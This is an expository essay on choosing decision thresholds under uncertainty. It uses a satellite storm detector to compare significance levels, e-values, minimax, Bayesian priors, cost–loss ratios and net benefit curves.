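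The preference makes sense if the geneticist cares about how strong the evidence from each result would be. A positive result from the (5%, 5%) test has a likelihood ratio of 19, and a negative result is equally strong evidence the other way. A positive result from the (10%, 0) test has a likelihood ratio of only 10, which Birnbaum would call weak, although a negative result would be conclusive. So the (5%, 5%) test guarantees fairly strong evidence, while the other two might give weaker evidence. If the evidence about the related genes were already conclusive, Birnbaum might prefer to take that risk for a chance at conclusive evidence about all the genes, and would then rank the (5%, 5%) test last.

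Under the coin-toss plan, the geneticist also knows which test the coin selected, and so knows whether the result is weak or conclusive. The plan's error rates don't reflect this difference from the (5%, 5%) test.

I think this is a good reply on behalf of scientists, but it doesn't help the satellite operator. A missed storm costs $10 million whichever test was used, and a needless day off costs $100,000 however convincing the alarm seemed. The operator is deciding *to* do something, so the Lindley–Savage argument applies.

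The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the costs of error also matter when scientists decide that something is true. As Kaivanto and Steel retell the argument, scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but the evidence is never conclusive. They therefore have to judge how much uncertainty to tolerate, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that "the scientist as scientist does make value judgments".

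Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to others. Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that only scientific aims, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should determine when they do so.

Even if Rudner is right, it doesn't follow that a scientist should use one fixed weight for all tests. People may use a published finding for purposes its author can't foresee, so there may be no single pair of costs to put into K.

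The operator can ignore this debate too, but the company that makes the detector can't. If the detector reports only yes or no, the company has already decided how much evidence counts as a yes. If it set the cheaper detector at 5%, it would be choosing a K of about 1.5 for every customer. It could instead take Jeffrey's advice, display the reading with the two curves, and let each customer set the level.

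### Deriving α from the costs and the base rate

Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory to work out what someone who tests at 5% must be assuming. The best significance level depends on K, which is the odds that a hypothesis is false multiplied by how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative. If the means under the two hypotheses are 2 standard deviations apart, 5% is the best level only when K is 3.63. If six hypotheses in a field are false for every one that is true, and a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, K is 12 and the best level is about 1.2%.

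Some philosophers have argued that α should be above 5% when false negatives are much worse than false positives. Kaivanto and Steel point out that this argument leaves out the base rate. If a false negative is 10 times as bad as a false positive but 100 hypotheses are false for every true one, K is 10, and 5% is still too high.

The best significance level can vary greatly with the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel take a 1971 estimate that a needless tuberculosis diagnosis is 1/400 as bad as a missed case, and apply it to a weak test, in which the mean readings for people with and without the disease are only 1 standard deviation apart.

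| Population | People with tuberculosis | Best α | Share of cases caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.05% | about 2% | about 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

The costs and the test are the same in all three rows. The base rate can also differ within a country. Tuberculosis has been up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. Kaivanto and Steel argue that using the general population's threshold in prisons can amount to valuing prisoners' lives less.

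Their other medical example is lead poisoning, using costs that DeBaun and Sox estimated in 1991. A false positive cost $105 more than a correct negative, a false negative cost $1,798 more than a correct positive, and the nationwide prevalence of lead poisoning was 12%. K is therefore about 0.43. For a test with means 2 standard deviations apart, the best α is 28%. The best α falls to 5% only when the test is almost perfect, with an area under the ROC curve of about 99.6%.

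Researchers have made similar proposals for other fields. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones. They found that the best α was far above the customary 2.5% for deadly diseases without good treatments, and below it for some less deadly diseases. In psychology, Miller and Ulrich, and Maier and Lakens, have also argued for considering both kinds of error when choosing α.

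Kaivanto and Steel accept that nobody could reasonably demand a separately optimized significance level for every scientific test, because the base rates and costs are too hard to estimate. The most one can ask is that 5% be roughly right for a field. An operator with good storm records and known costs has less reason to rely on a conventional level.

### What if the costs are settled only after the reading?

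The usual guarantee on false positives requires fixing the significance level before seeing the data. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemiologist who rejects the null hypothesis at the 1% level if the p-value is 1% and at the 5% level if it is 5%. If the epidemiologist would do this for any p-value up to 10%, the actual false positive rate is 10%.

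Even honest people can run into this problem, because the consequences of a wrong decision may change once the results are in. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine trial. Health officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine seems to work. The results are better than expected and the virus is spreading faster, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40, which would waste more if the vaccine is ineffective.

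Suppose the officials want their average loss to be at most ℓ if the vaccine doesn't work. For a program that would waste 20ℓ, they can require a p-value of at most 5%, since 5% of 20ℓ is ℓ. By the same reasoning, they could require 1% for a program that would waste 100ℓ and 0.2% for one that would waste 500ℓ. Each requirement is safe if the officials commit to one program in advance. But if they wait for the p-value and choose the most drastic program it allows, their average loss is

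4% × 20ℓ + 0.8% × 100ℓ + 0.2% × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ

The percentages are the chances that an ineffective vaccine gives a p-value between 1% and 5%, between 0.2% and 1%, and below 0.2%. With more programs to choose from, the average loss can grow without limit. (Grünwald also gives a figure of 3ℓ for a case in which the data determine which program the officials consider. That calculation includes p-values between 1% and 2% for the 100ℓ program, which the rule wouldn't allow. Without them the figure is 2ℓ, and no way of choosing among these three programs gives more than 2.6ℓ.)

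Grünwald solves this by replacing the p-value with an *e-value*, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The officials may choose a program only if its potential waste is at most ℓ times the e-value. If the vaccine doesn't work, their loss therefore averages at most ℓ, no matter how or when they chose the program.

For two fully specified hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is an e-value. If a false positive would cause a loss of 20ℓ, the likelihood ratio must therefore be at least 20, which is stricter than requiring a p-value of 5%. This requirement raises the alarm level on the cheaper storm detector from 1.64 to 2.50 and lowers the hit rate from 91% to 69%. Grünwald reports a similar drawback for estimates, with confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide as usual in a standard case. E-values also aren't yet available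 for many common kinds of analysis.

For the satellite, the stricter requirement would save money. Acting only on likelihood ratios of at least 20 would cost $370 million with the cheaper detector and $38 million with the improved one, compared with $587 million and $500 million at α = 5%. A fixed likelihood ratio gives the two errors the same relative weight on every detector, as the Lindley–Savage argument requires. It also helps that 20 is fairly close to the operator's K of 9.99.

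Later work has extended these results. Chugg and colleagues show that if a test must keep its guarantee when α depends on the data, the best tests are all based on e-values. They acknowledge that the guarantee then concerns average losses instead of the probability of an error, which some researchers may not like. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) develops methods for choosing α afterwards with the approximate tests and intervals used for large samples. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) warns against the common habit of reporting whichever of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 the result beats, which is invalid with p-values but allowed with e-values.

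A Bayesian needs no new method. Chugg and colleagues prove that using the posterior probability with whatever costs turn up gives the lowest expected cost overall. Suppose the cheaper detector reads 2.4, which would normally justify switching off the satellite, but today's service turns out to be worth $300,000 instead of $100,000. K triples to about 30, the alarm level rises to 2.63, and the operator leaves the satellite on. This assumes that the service's higher value isn't evidence for or against a storm. The result also depends on the prior, so the Bayesian can't promise a limit on false positives to someone who rejects that prior.

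E-values give a guarantee without requiring a prior, but someone who has a good prior can lose a lot of money by relying on them instead. The operator still has to set the limit ℓ in advance, and Grünwald suggests using the cost of doing nothing when one should have acted. Here that is $10 million, or 100 times the cost of a false alarm, so any likelihood ratio above 0.01 would justify switching off. The cheaper detector gives such a reading on 51% of quiet days. The average loss on a quiet day would be about $51,000, well within the limit, but the total over 100,000 days would be about $5.1 billion, five times the cost of never switching off.

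## What if nobody knows how often the event happens?

A frequentist and a Bayesian choose the same action when they use the same recorded base rate. Now suppose the operator moves the satellite to an orbit where nobody has kept storm records, so the base rate is unknown. The first detector still sounds on 95% of storm days and 2% of quiet days, and the two mistakes still cost $10 million and $100,000. Frequentists and Bayesians replace the missing base rate in different ways, but sometimes the operator can decide without choosing between their methods.

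### Is the rate above the break-even point?

Solving the decision rule for r gives the *break-even base rate*, at which acting on an alarm and ignoring it cost the same:

f·C_FP / (f·C_FP + h·C_FN)

For the satellite this is $2,000 / ($2,000 + $9,500,000), which gives the earlier figure of one day in 4,751. After an alarm, the operator only needs to know whether storms are more common than that. If one expert estimates one storm in 300 days and another estimates one in 3,000, the operator should switch the satellite off under either estimate. The operator should also leave it on when the detector is silent, because switching off every day is worthwhile only if storms happen at least once in about six days.

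If the operator always finds out afterwards whether there was a storm, a few years may settle the question. At the break-even rate, ten years would bring 0.7 true alarms on average, and the chance of three or more is about 4%, so three true alarms in ten years are fairly good evidence that the alarms are worth acting on. Showing that they aren't takes longer, because the operator would need about 39 years without a storm to rule out rates above the break-even point with 95% confidence.

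### Estimating the rate from the alarms

Often nobody finds out which alarms were true. The operator can still count them. The share of days with an alarm is r·h + (1 − r)·f, so

r = (share of days with an alarm − f) / (h − f)

With one storm in a thousand days, the alarm sounds on 2.093% of days, and the formula gives the correct rate, (0.02093 − 0.02)/0.93 = 0.001. But the formula works only if f is almost exactly right. The table shows what happens when the operator assumes that f is 2% and it is really 1.9% or 2.1%.

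| True storm rate | True f | Days with an alarm | Estimated storm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.093% | 0.100% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.993% | −0.007% |
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.100% | 0.108% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 11.39% | 10.1% |

The error in f hardly matters when storms are common, but it can reduce the estimated storm rate to zero when they are rare, or produce a plausible rate when there are none. A manufacturer who measured f on 10,000 quiet days would know it only to within about 0.27 percentage points, while the storms add just 0.093 points to the share of days with an alarm.

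At the break-even rate, the alarm sounds on 2.02% of days instead of 2.09%. Even an operator who knew f perfectly would need to count alarms for about 400 years to tell those two figures apart reliably.

Sometimes an instrument is designed for a place with one base rate and used in a place with another, and the operator knows both rates. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) considers medical classifiers, which developers often train on data with a much higher share of ill people than a clinic will see. To correct for the difference, multiply the classifier's odds of illness by the prior odds in the clinic and divide by the prior odds in the training data. If engineers had developed the storm detector on data in which half the days had storms, an alarm would mean a 97.9% chance of a storm. Where storms occur on one day in 1,000, the same alarm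 would mean a 4.5% chance, and at one day in 10,000 it would mean 0.5%, which is too low to act on.

This correction assumes that ill people produce the same range of test results wherever they live, and only their number differs. For the satellite, it would fail if storms in the new orbit were weaker as well as rarer, because h would change too. The correction also requires knowing the new rate. When that rate is unknown, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's costs over the range of plausible base rates. They add that the classifier's probabilities then need to be accurate only within the corresponding band. However, averaging requires giving each rate a weight, which is already close to a Bayesian approach.

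### Supplying a degree of belief

A Bayesian without records turns other knowledge, such as the physics of storms or what has happened to satellites in similar orbits, into a probability distribution over possible storm rates. For a single decision, only the average of that distribution matters, because each action's expected cost changes in proportion to the storm rate. Suppose the Bayesian considers rates of one storm in 1,000 days and one in 10,000 equally likely. The average is about one in 1,800, which is above the break-even point, so the Bayesian acts on the alarm, although ignoring it would be right if the rate were known to be one in 10,000.

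Choosing a distribution is harder when one knows almost nothing, because distributions that seem neutral can lead to different decisions. If the Bayesian treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average rate is 50%, and the Bayesian would switch off the satellite regardless of the detector's reading. If the Bayesian instead spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from one in a million to 100%, the average is about 7%, and the Bayesian would follow the detector.

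Data soon correct the first of these priors, whose average falls to 1/(n + 2) after n days without a storm. The Bayesian would keep the satellite off for the first five days and then start following the detector. If no storm ever came, the Bayesian would begin to ignore alarms after about 13 years, rather than the 39 years that 95% confidence requires. The two waits differ, even though both are calculated from the same storm-free record, because the Bayesian switches as soon as ignoring alarms has the smaller expected loss, while the confidence limit protects against the possibility that storms are more common than the record suggests.

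### A guarantee that holds whatever the rate

Ronald Fisher found rules for estimating unknown quantities that hold whatever the prior probabilities. Soon afterwards, Neyman and Pearson looked for conclusions about hypotheses that hold in the same way. They thought that testing hypotheses was a different problem from estimation and needed its own treatment.

The detector is wrong on 5% of storm days and 2% of quiet days, so it is wrong at most 5% of the time overall, however common storms are. But if some storms are so weak that the readings look the same as on quiet days, then h equals f for those storms, and either the false positive rate or the false negative rate must be at least one half. In a footnote, Neyman and Pearson considered leaving out alternatives that differ only slightly from the null hypothesis, because missing them might not be serious enough to count as an error.

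The operator's two errors cost such different amounts that the operator needs a guarantee about money, not just about the number of errors. Wald's *minimax* criterion provides one. Under it, the operator chooses the policy whose worst expected cost across the possible states, here a storm and a quiet day, is smallest.

Suppose the operator switches off after every alarm and also on a randomly chosen share s of the silent days. The average cost is $500,000 × (1 − s) on a storm day, because only undetected storms can do damage, and $2,000 + $98,000 × s on a quiet day. Increasing s lowers the storm-day cost and raises the quiet-day cost, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at s = 83%.

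| Policy | Average cost on a storm day | Average cost on a quiet day | Average cost per day with one storm in 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | $10,000,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Follow the detector | $500,000 | $2,000 | $2,498 |
| Always act | $0 | $100,000 | $99,900 |
| Minimax | $83,612 | $83,612 | $83,612 |

The minimax policy caps the expected cost at about $84,000 a day, and no other policy has a lower cap. But it costs that much even when storms are rare. If storms occur on one day in a thousand, that is 33 times the expected cost of following the detector.

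Hult's *Lecture 6*, a set of notes on decision theory, gives a way to check that a policy is minimax. The check requires a base rate at which no other policy has a lower expected cost. If the policy's expected cost in each state is no higher than its expected cost at that base rate, the policy is minimax. The base rate is then called *least favorable*, because even an operator who knew the base rate would face a higher expected cost there than at any other rate. For the satellite, the least favorable rate is one storm in about six days, so the minimax operator acts as if storms were 164 times as common as they were in the old orbit.

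The costs in the table are net of what the right action would have cost, so this is strictly *minimax regret*. Using total costs would make the result even more cautious. If switching off for a day also loses $100,000 of service when there is a storm, the lowest possible worst-case cost is $100,000, and only switching off every day achieves it, so the operator would have no use for the detector.

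Minimax also supports the cartoon's first statistician. At even money, betting on the neutrino detector's answer loses at most one time in 36, whether or not the sun has exploded, and no other way of betting has a better guarantee. Someone who is sure that the sun hasn't exploded would give up that guarantee and bet that it hasn't, whatever the detector's answer.

Minimax is extravagant mostly because it allows for a storm every day, so even a rough upper limit on the base rate makes it far more sensible. If the operator is sure only that storms come on fewer than one day in ten, the minimax policy is to follow the detector, which caps the expected cost at $51,800 a day. With a limit of one day in 100, the policy is the same and the cap falls to $6,980.

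Guarantees of this kind can also keep the worst-case loss small when data are plentiful. A contributor to pav3l's thread who ran A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors, described a rule of picking the first version to get 296 sales or sign-ups ahead. If the two success rates differ by 1%, the rule picks the better version 95% of the time. If they differ by less, it picks the wrong version more often, but each mistake matters less. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its size shows that the expected loss from picking the wrong version never exceeds about 0.1% of successes, whatever the true difference. Storms are too rare for the operator to get such a small worst-case loss by waiting for 296 of them.

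### Minimax before and after the reading

Unlike expected loss, minimax can't be worked out separately for each reading, so applying it before looking at the detector can lead to a different decision than applying it afterward.

Suppose the operator applies minimax only after seeing the detector's reading. If the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so could the posterior probability of a storm, whether or not the alarm sounded. The operator therefore balances the two costs as if there were no detector, and switches off 99% of the time whatever the reading. This costs an average of about $99,000 on both storm days and quiet days. The plan made in advance averages about $84,000 on both, so it is better whether or not a storm comes.

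In the simplest example in Grünwald and Halpern's *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), someone has to predict whether a quantity is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. They will receive a signal first, but nobody knows how it is related to the quantity. If they plan in advance, the minimax choice is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Once a signal arrives, the probability of a 1 given that signal could be anything, so the minimax choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The paper calls this change of plan *time inconsistency*, and the person can foresee it before receiving any signal.

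The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who has studied such cases since the 1980s, showed that people who don't minimize expected loss under a single probability distribution can reach different decisions depending on whether they choose a whole policy (the normal form) or an action for the reading at hand (the extensive form). These people include Bayesians who use a set of priors and prepare for the worst one.

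Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining two games against a bookie who wants the decision maker to lose. If the bookie must choose a probability distribution before the reading, the plan made in advance is right, both before and after the reading. If the bookie can choose after seeing the reading, the calculation made after the reading is right. In the second game, extra information can leave the decision maker worse off, because the bookie sees it too.

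The satellite's new orbit is more like the first game, because its storm rate doesn't change when the detector sounds. An operator who applies minimax after each reading guards against very common storms on silent days and very rare ones on days with an alarm, although the same orbit can't have both. Grünwald and Halpern prove that this conflict disappears if the set of distributions is *rectangular*. Roughly, this means that any possible frequency of readings can be combined with any possible posterior probability for each reading. The satellite's set isn't rectangular, because a single storm rate determines both the frequency of readings and the posterior probabilities.

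Limiting the range of rates also helps here. If storms come on at most one day in ten, applying minimax after the reading means leaving the satellite on when the detector is silent and switching it off after 99% of alarms, which is almost the same as the plan made in advance. If every plausible rate is between one in 4,751 and one in seven, both versions of minimax lead to the same decisions, as does a Bayesian analysis with any prior over that range.

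### Does every sensible policy contain a base rate?

Wald's *complete class theorem* is the best evidence for the Bayesian claim that frequentists use a prior without knowing it. According to the theorem, if there are finitely many possible states, every undominated policy is a *Bayes policy*, one with the lowest expected loss under some prior.

The idea of the proof can be shown on a graph with two states. Each policy is a point, with its average cost on storm days on one axis and on quiet days on the other. As in the Lindley–Savage argument, choosing between two policies by tossing a weighted coin can give any point on the line between them, so the region of possible costs has no dents. An undominated policy is on the lower left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of storm days and quiet days, and these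 weights amount to a base rate. For the minimax policy, the base rate is one in six.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs more conditions. Wald proved versions for *compact* sets of states (roughly, sets that are bounded and include their edges) in which costs vary smoothly from one state to the next. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews what happens without such conditions. Suppose someone wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with a small squared error, and the mean could be any number. No other method dominates the average of the measurements, but the average isn't a Bayes policy, because any prior would pull the estimate at least slightly towards the values it favors. It is only a limit of Bayes policies whose priors are spread ever more widely.

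Under further conditions, every undominated policy is a limit of Bayes policies, but some limits of Bayes policies are dominated. For example, Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more means at once, another method dominates the averages, even though the averages are a limit of Bayes policies. Duanmu and Roy restore a close link between being undominated and being Bayes by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. They also prove that if the set of states is compact and losses vary continuously, a policy is Bayes exactly when no other policy beats it by at least some fixed amount in every state.

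*Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, an essay on the theorem, suggests that the theorem might persuade a frequentist to prefer Bayesian posteriors to confidence intervals, and describes its conditions as weak. The conditions are stronger than that for many estimation problems, but they hold easily for the satellite because there are only two states.

Even there, the operator need not believe the base rate that describes the policy, and that rate may be wrong. The minimax operator may only want to cap the expected cost. Hult's version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that every alarm level on the cheaper detector is undominated. That includes the level of 1.0, which in the old orbit cost more than having no detector but would suit an orbit with a storm every 23 days.

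Jacob Steinhardt makes this objection more generally in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. The theorem guarantees that a better Bayesian policy exists whenever a policy is dominated, but it doesn't help anyone choose a good policy. Steinhardt would therefore prefer a slightly dominated policy that is close to the best over an undominated one that is far from it.

In the satellite example, a dominated policy can cost far less than an undominated one. Suppose a careless operator follows the first detector but forgets to respond to 1% of alarms and switches off by mistake on 0.1% of silent days. Following the detector without these mistakes dominates this policy. With one storm in a thousand days, the careless policy costs $2,670 a day, while the minimax policy, which is undominated, costs about $84,000.

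### Cookie jars and two kinds of guarantee

The Hacker News commenter who gave the decision rule with the wrong error rate also explained why people might reasonably want different guarantees. The comment links to an example about a delivered jar of 100 chocolate-chip cookies, which may be of type A, B, C or D. Someone draws one cookie, counts its chips and tries to name, with 70% reliability, a set of types that includes the right one.

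| Chips | Cookies in A | Cookies in B | Cookies in C | Cookies in D | Bayesian's answer | A frequentist's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 27 | C or D | none |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 70 | C or D | B, C or D |
| 2 | 70 | 24 | 0 | 1 | A | A or B |
| 3 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 1 | A or B | B |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 67 | 1 | C | B or C |

The Bayesian starts with a 25% probability for each type of jar, reads across a row, and forms a *credible interval* by adding the most probable types until their probabilities total at least 70%. The frequentist reads down each column and picks numbers of chips that cover at least 70% of the cookies in that jar. The *confidence interval* for a given cookie is every type of jar whose chosen numbers include that cookie's number of chips. There is more than one way to construct this interval.

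If the jar is type B, the Bayesian is right only when the cookie has three chips, which happens 20% of the time. If a hundred people used this method on B jars, about 80 would be wrong, and each would report a posterior probability of over 70%. The frequentist is right at least 70% of the time for every type of jar. But if the cookie has no chips, the frequentist's set is empty, so it must be wrong. If the cookie has three chips, the frequentist names only B, although A is more probable when all four types are equally common.

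Averaged over the four types of jar, both methods are right 79% of the time, but the Bayesian's mistakes are concentrated on one type of jar and the frequentist's on certain cookies. The commenter compared this with describing a computer program's speed by its average or worst-case running time. The average is useful to someone who runs the program constantly on typical data, and the worst case to someone who can't tolerate a delay.

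The average-case guarantee is normally the useful one for the satellite, because the operator pays the total cost. If storms came on one day in 10,000, the cheapest policy would be to ignore every alarm, but that policy would be wrong on every storm day. A regulator responsible for what happens in storms might not accept it.

A Bayesian in the thread replied that concern about the worst case belongs in the *utility function*, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is. This is right about disasters, since C_FN should be higher than $10 million if losing the satellite would bankrupt the operator. But the Bayesian also proposed a utility equal to the lowest possible profit from each decision, however unlikely that profit is. Anyone using that utility would be applying minimax after the reading, with all its problems, and would get no benefit from the posterior.

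### Is one of the schools wrong?

Sewell (2024), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, rejects any compromise between frequentist and Bayesian methods. Sewell concludes that frequentist tests and confidence intervals are "wrong in principle as methods to solve inference problems", and that schools should teach them only later, as history. Sewell defines an inference problem as one that asks for a probability distribution over the unknowns that is consistent with the data. Frequentist methods automatically fail by that definition because they don't provide such a distribution. Sewell therefore also tests both approaches against seven weaker common-sense criteria, and finds that frequentist tests violate all of them while Bayesian methods satisfy them.

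Sewell's practical arguments are harder to dismiss. In one example based on a real problem, a frequentist test with a fixed sample size may need over 3,000 times as much data as a Bayesian analysis, even though the Bayesian analysis doesn't start with an informative prior. Sewell also shows that the confidence level from a frequentist test generally contains less information about the unknowns than the posterior, so a reader can't recover the posterior from it. Sewell proposes a procedure, "let the data decide", meant to give a manufacturer and a regulator who want different priors a reason to agree on one.

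Although these are strong reasons to want a posterior when deciding what to believe about this particular alarm, they don't provide the missing base rate. The operator in the new orbit can calculate a posterior from any prior, but whether acting on it saves money still depends on how often storms actually occur.

Steinhardt's defense of frequentist methods starts with what each side has to assume. Bayesian methods are guaranteed to do at least as well on average as any other method, but only if the data were generated according to the prior, which Steinhardt thinks is rarely true. Many frequentist methods have a weaker guarantee but need a weaker assumption. In *online learning*, for example, a gambler sees how other people bet on each horse race before betting. After enough races, the gambler is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best of those people, even if there are a billion of them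 and the race results follow no pattern. To expect good results, the gambler only has to assume that one of them bets well.

A commenter defending Bayesianism replied that it is meant to explain why methods, including frequentist ones, work when they do, rather than to be a toolbox. Steinhardt's point that the theory doesn't tell people which method to use can also be true.

In the new orbit, the operator could use online learning to choose among never switching off, following the detector and always switching off, giving more weight to whichever policy has cost least so far. This requires no prior, but the operator must find out each day whether there was a storm. Because a single storm costs so much, the guarantees are weak. Under the simplest standard one, the operator could lose $2.3 billion more than the best of the three policies over 100,000 days, which is worse than never switching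 off. A sharper guarantee reduces the excess to about $85 million if the operator can predict roughly what the best policy will cost, but over ten years the excess could still be $25 million. With one storm in a thousand days, the operator's expected cost over those ten years could be as high as $34 million, compared with $9 million for following the detector from the start and $36.5 million for never switching off.

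## How are the costs of the two mistakes worked out?

The two costs can be as hard to establish as the base rate. The calculation starts with the full cost of each of the four possible outcomes. Suppose a storm does $2 million of damage to the satellite's solar panels even when the satellite is off.

| | Storm | No storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off | $2.1 million | $100,000 |
| Leave on | $12.1 million | $0 |

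If the probability of a storm is p, switching off has the lower expected cost when

p × ($12.1 million − $2.1 million) > (1 − p) × ($100,000 − $0)

The decision depends only on the difference between the two figures in each column. The difference is $10 million in the storm column, which is C_FN, and $100,000 in the other column, which is C_FP. If the panel damage were $200 million instead of $2 million, both figures in the storm column would rise by the same amount, so the operator would make the same decisions.

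A loss that no action can prevent therefore does not count toward C_FN. If the sun in the cartoon had exploded, everyone would die whatever precautions they took, so C_FN would be zero. The break-even probability would then be 100%, and there would be no reason to act even if the alarm were certain to be right.

It's easier to make this mistake when a precaution prevents only part of the loss. If switching off saved half the electronics instead of all, C_FN would be $5 million and the break-even probability would double to about 2%, even though the storm would be just as destructive.

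### The same threshold in meteorology and medicine

Weather forecasters use a shorter version of the rule, the *cost–loss model*. In *Predictability and economic value*, someone threatened by bad weather can pay C for protection or risk a loss of L. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes, and going without it costs p·L on average, so protection is worth buying if

p > C/L

According to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, Ångström used this ratio in papers from 1919 and 1922 to describe the users of forecasts. Thompson and Brier stated the rule for repeated decisions in 1955, and from the 1960s Allan Murphy developed the model further.

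C/L is the break-even probability in different notation. A needless precaution costs C, so C_FP = C. Someone who takes a precaution in time avoids the loss L but still pays C, so C_FN = L − C. Substituting these into C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN) gives C/L. For the satellite, L is $10.1 million and the ratio is 0.99%, as before. If the operator mistakenly used L − C, which is $10 million, in place of L, the threshold would hardly change. But if protection costs half of the loss it prevents, the same mistake would raise the threshold from 50% to 100%.

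*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the chance of bad weather is above 10%. The threshold is much lower in a snow example from Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, where $3,000 to $4,000 of protection guards against a $1 million loss, so a 0.4% chance of snow is enough to justify the protection.

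Doctors know the rule as the *treatment threshold*, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived in 1975. If treatment gives a net benefit of B to a patient who has the disease and does a net harm of C to one who doesn't, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above C/(B + C). The formula looks different from the forecasters' because the treatment's harms have been subtracted from B, while the price of protection has not been subtracted from L.

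*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) gives an example in which treatment saves the life of anyone with the disease, and the harm to a healthy patient is a hundredth as large as that benefit. The patient has a 20% chance of having the disease, and the test result is uninformative. The doctor should still treat, because treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above about 1%. Kaplow also considers the reverse case, in which banning a harmless activity is 100 times as bad as allowing a harmful one. An activity that was 80% likely to be harmful should then stay legal even after evidence of harm with a likelihood ratio of 10, because that evidence raises the probability of harm to 97.6% and the threshold for a ban is 99%.

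Since thresholds differ so much, a yes-or-no forecast can't suit everyone. Many weather services run a model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that predict an event as its probability. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* points out that users of such a forecast can each act at their own cost–loss ratio, while users of a single run can only do what it indicates. A Met Office review (2023) concluded that most members of the public would make better decisions with information about uncertainty.

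### Net benefit

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves, which show net benefit in true positives instead of money. Over 100,000 days, the first detector's net benefit is 75, because its false alarms offset about 20 of the 95 storms it catches. It is as useful as a detector that catches 75 out of 100 storms and never gives a false alarm.

The next table shows how the net benefit changes if a day's service is worth more or less than $100,000. Never switching off has a net benefit of zero in every row.

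| Cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | Follow the detector | Always switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 93.0 | 0.1 |
| $100,000 | 0.99% | 75.0 | −899 |
| $300,000 | 2.9% | 35.1 | −2,897 |
| $1,000,000 | 9.1% | −104.8 | −9,890 |

The decision curve for a fixed instrument always falls as the threshold rises, so the threshold has to be chosen from the costs of the two mistakes rather than from the curve. In their guidance on medical prediction models, Ben Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report net benefit with a decision curve, among other measures.

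Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit is the number of events minus the cost of all errors, measured in missed events. The operator's errors cost $249.8 million, which is as bad as missing 25 storms, so the net benefit for 100 storms is 100 − 25 = 75.

### Should you take an umbrella?

In 1996, Robert Matthews used base rates to argue that British walkers should ignore forecasts of rain. According to Times Higher Education's report of the calculation, it rains in about one hour in 12, and the Met Office's forecasts were 83% accurate. If they were equally accurate for wet and dry hours, then out of 100 wet hours and 1,100 dry ones, the forecaster would predict rain for 83 of the wet hours and 187 of the dry ones. A forecast of rain would therefore be wrong more than twice as often as it was right. The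 Irish Times' *Getting wet on your way to the shops* does a similar calculation with a base rate of 10% and an accuracy of 80%. With those figures, 8 of 26 rain forecasts come true, or 31%, though the newspaper gives 39%.

Matthews's advice to leave the umbrella at home doesn't follow from the error rates alone. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast carries it needlessly 187 times and is kept dry by it 83 times. That is worthwhile if getting wet is more than 2.25 times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly, and many people would probably think it is, at least on the way to a job interview. For someone who thinks getting wet is more than 54 times as bad, an umbrella is worth carrying even when the forecast is dry, because it rains in 17 of the 930 hours forecast to be dry.

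The length of the walk also matters, because the base rate of one in 12 is for a single hour and someone who is out all afternoon is more likely to get rained on.

Forecasts have improved since then. Rob Thompson of the University of Reading says in Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* that a four-day forecast is now as accurate as a 24-hour one was 30 years ago. That comparison doesn't give a hit rate or a false positive rate for hourly rain, but if both error rates had halved, from 17% to 8.5%, a forecast of rain would be right about half the time, even with rain as uncommon as before. The umbrella would then be worth taking for anyone who dislikes getting wet slightly more than carrying it, so Matthews's advice would suit far fewer people.

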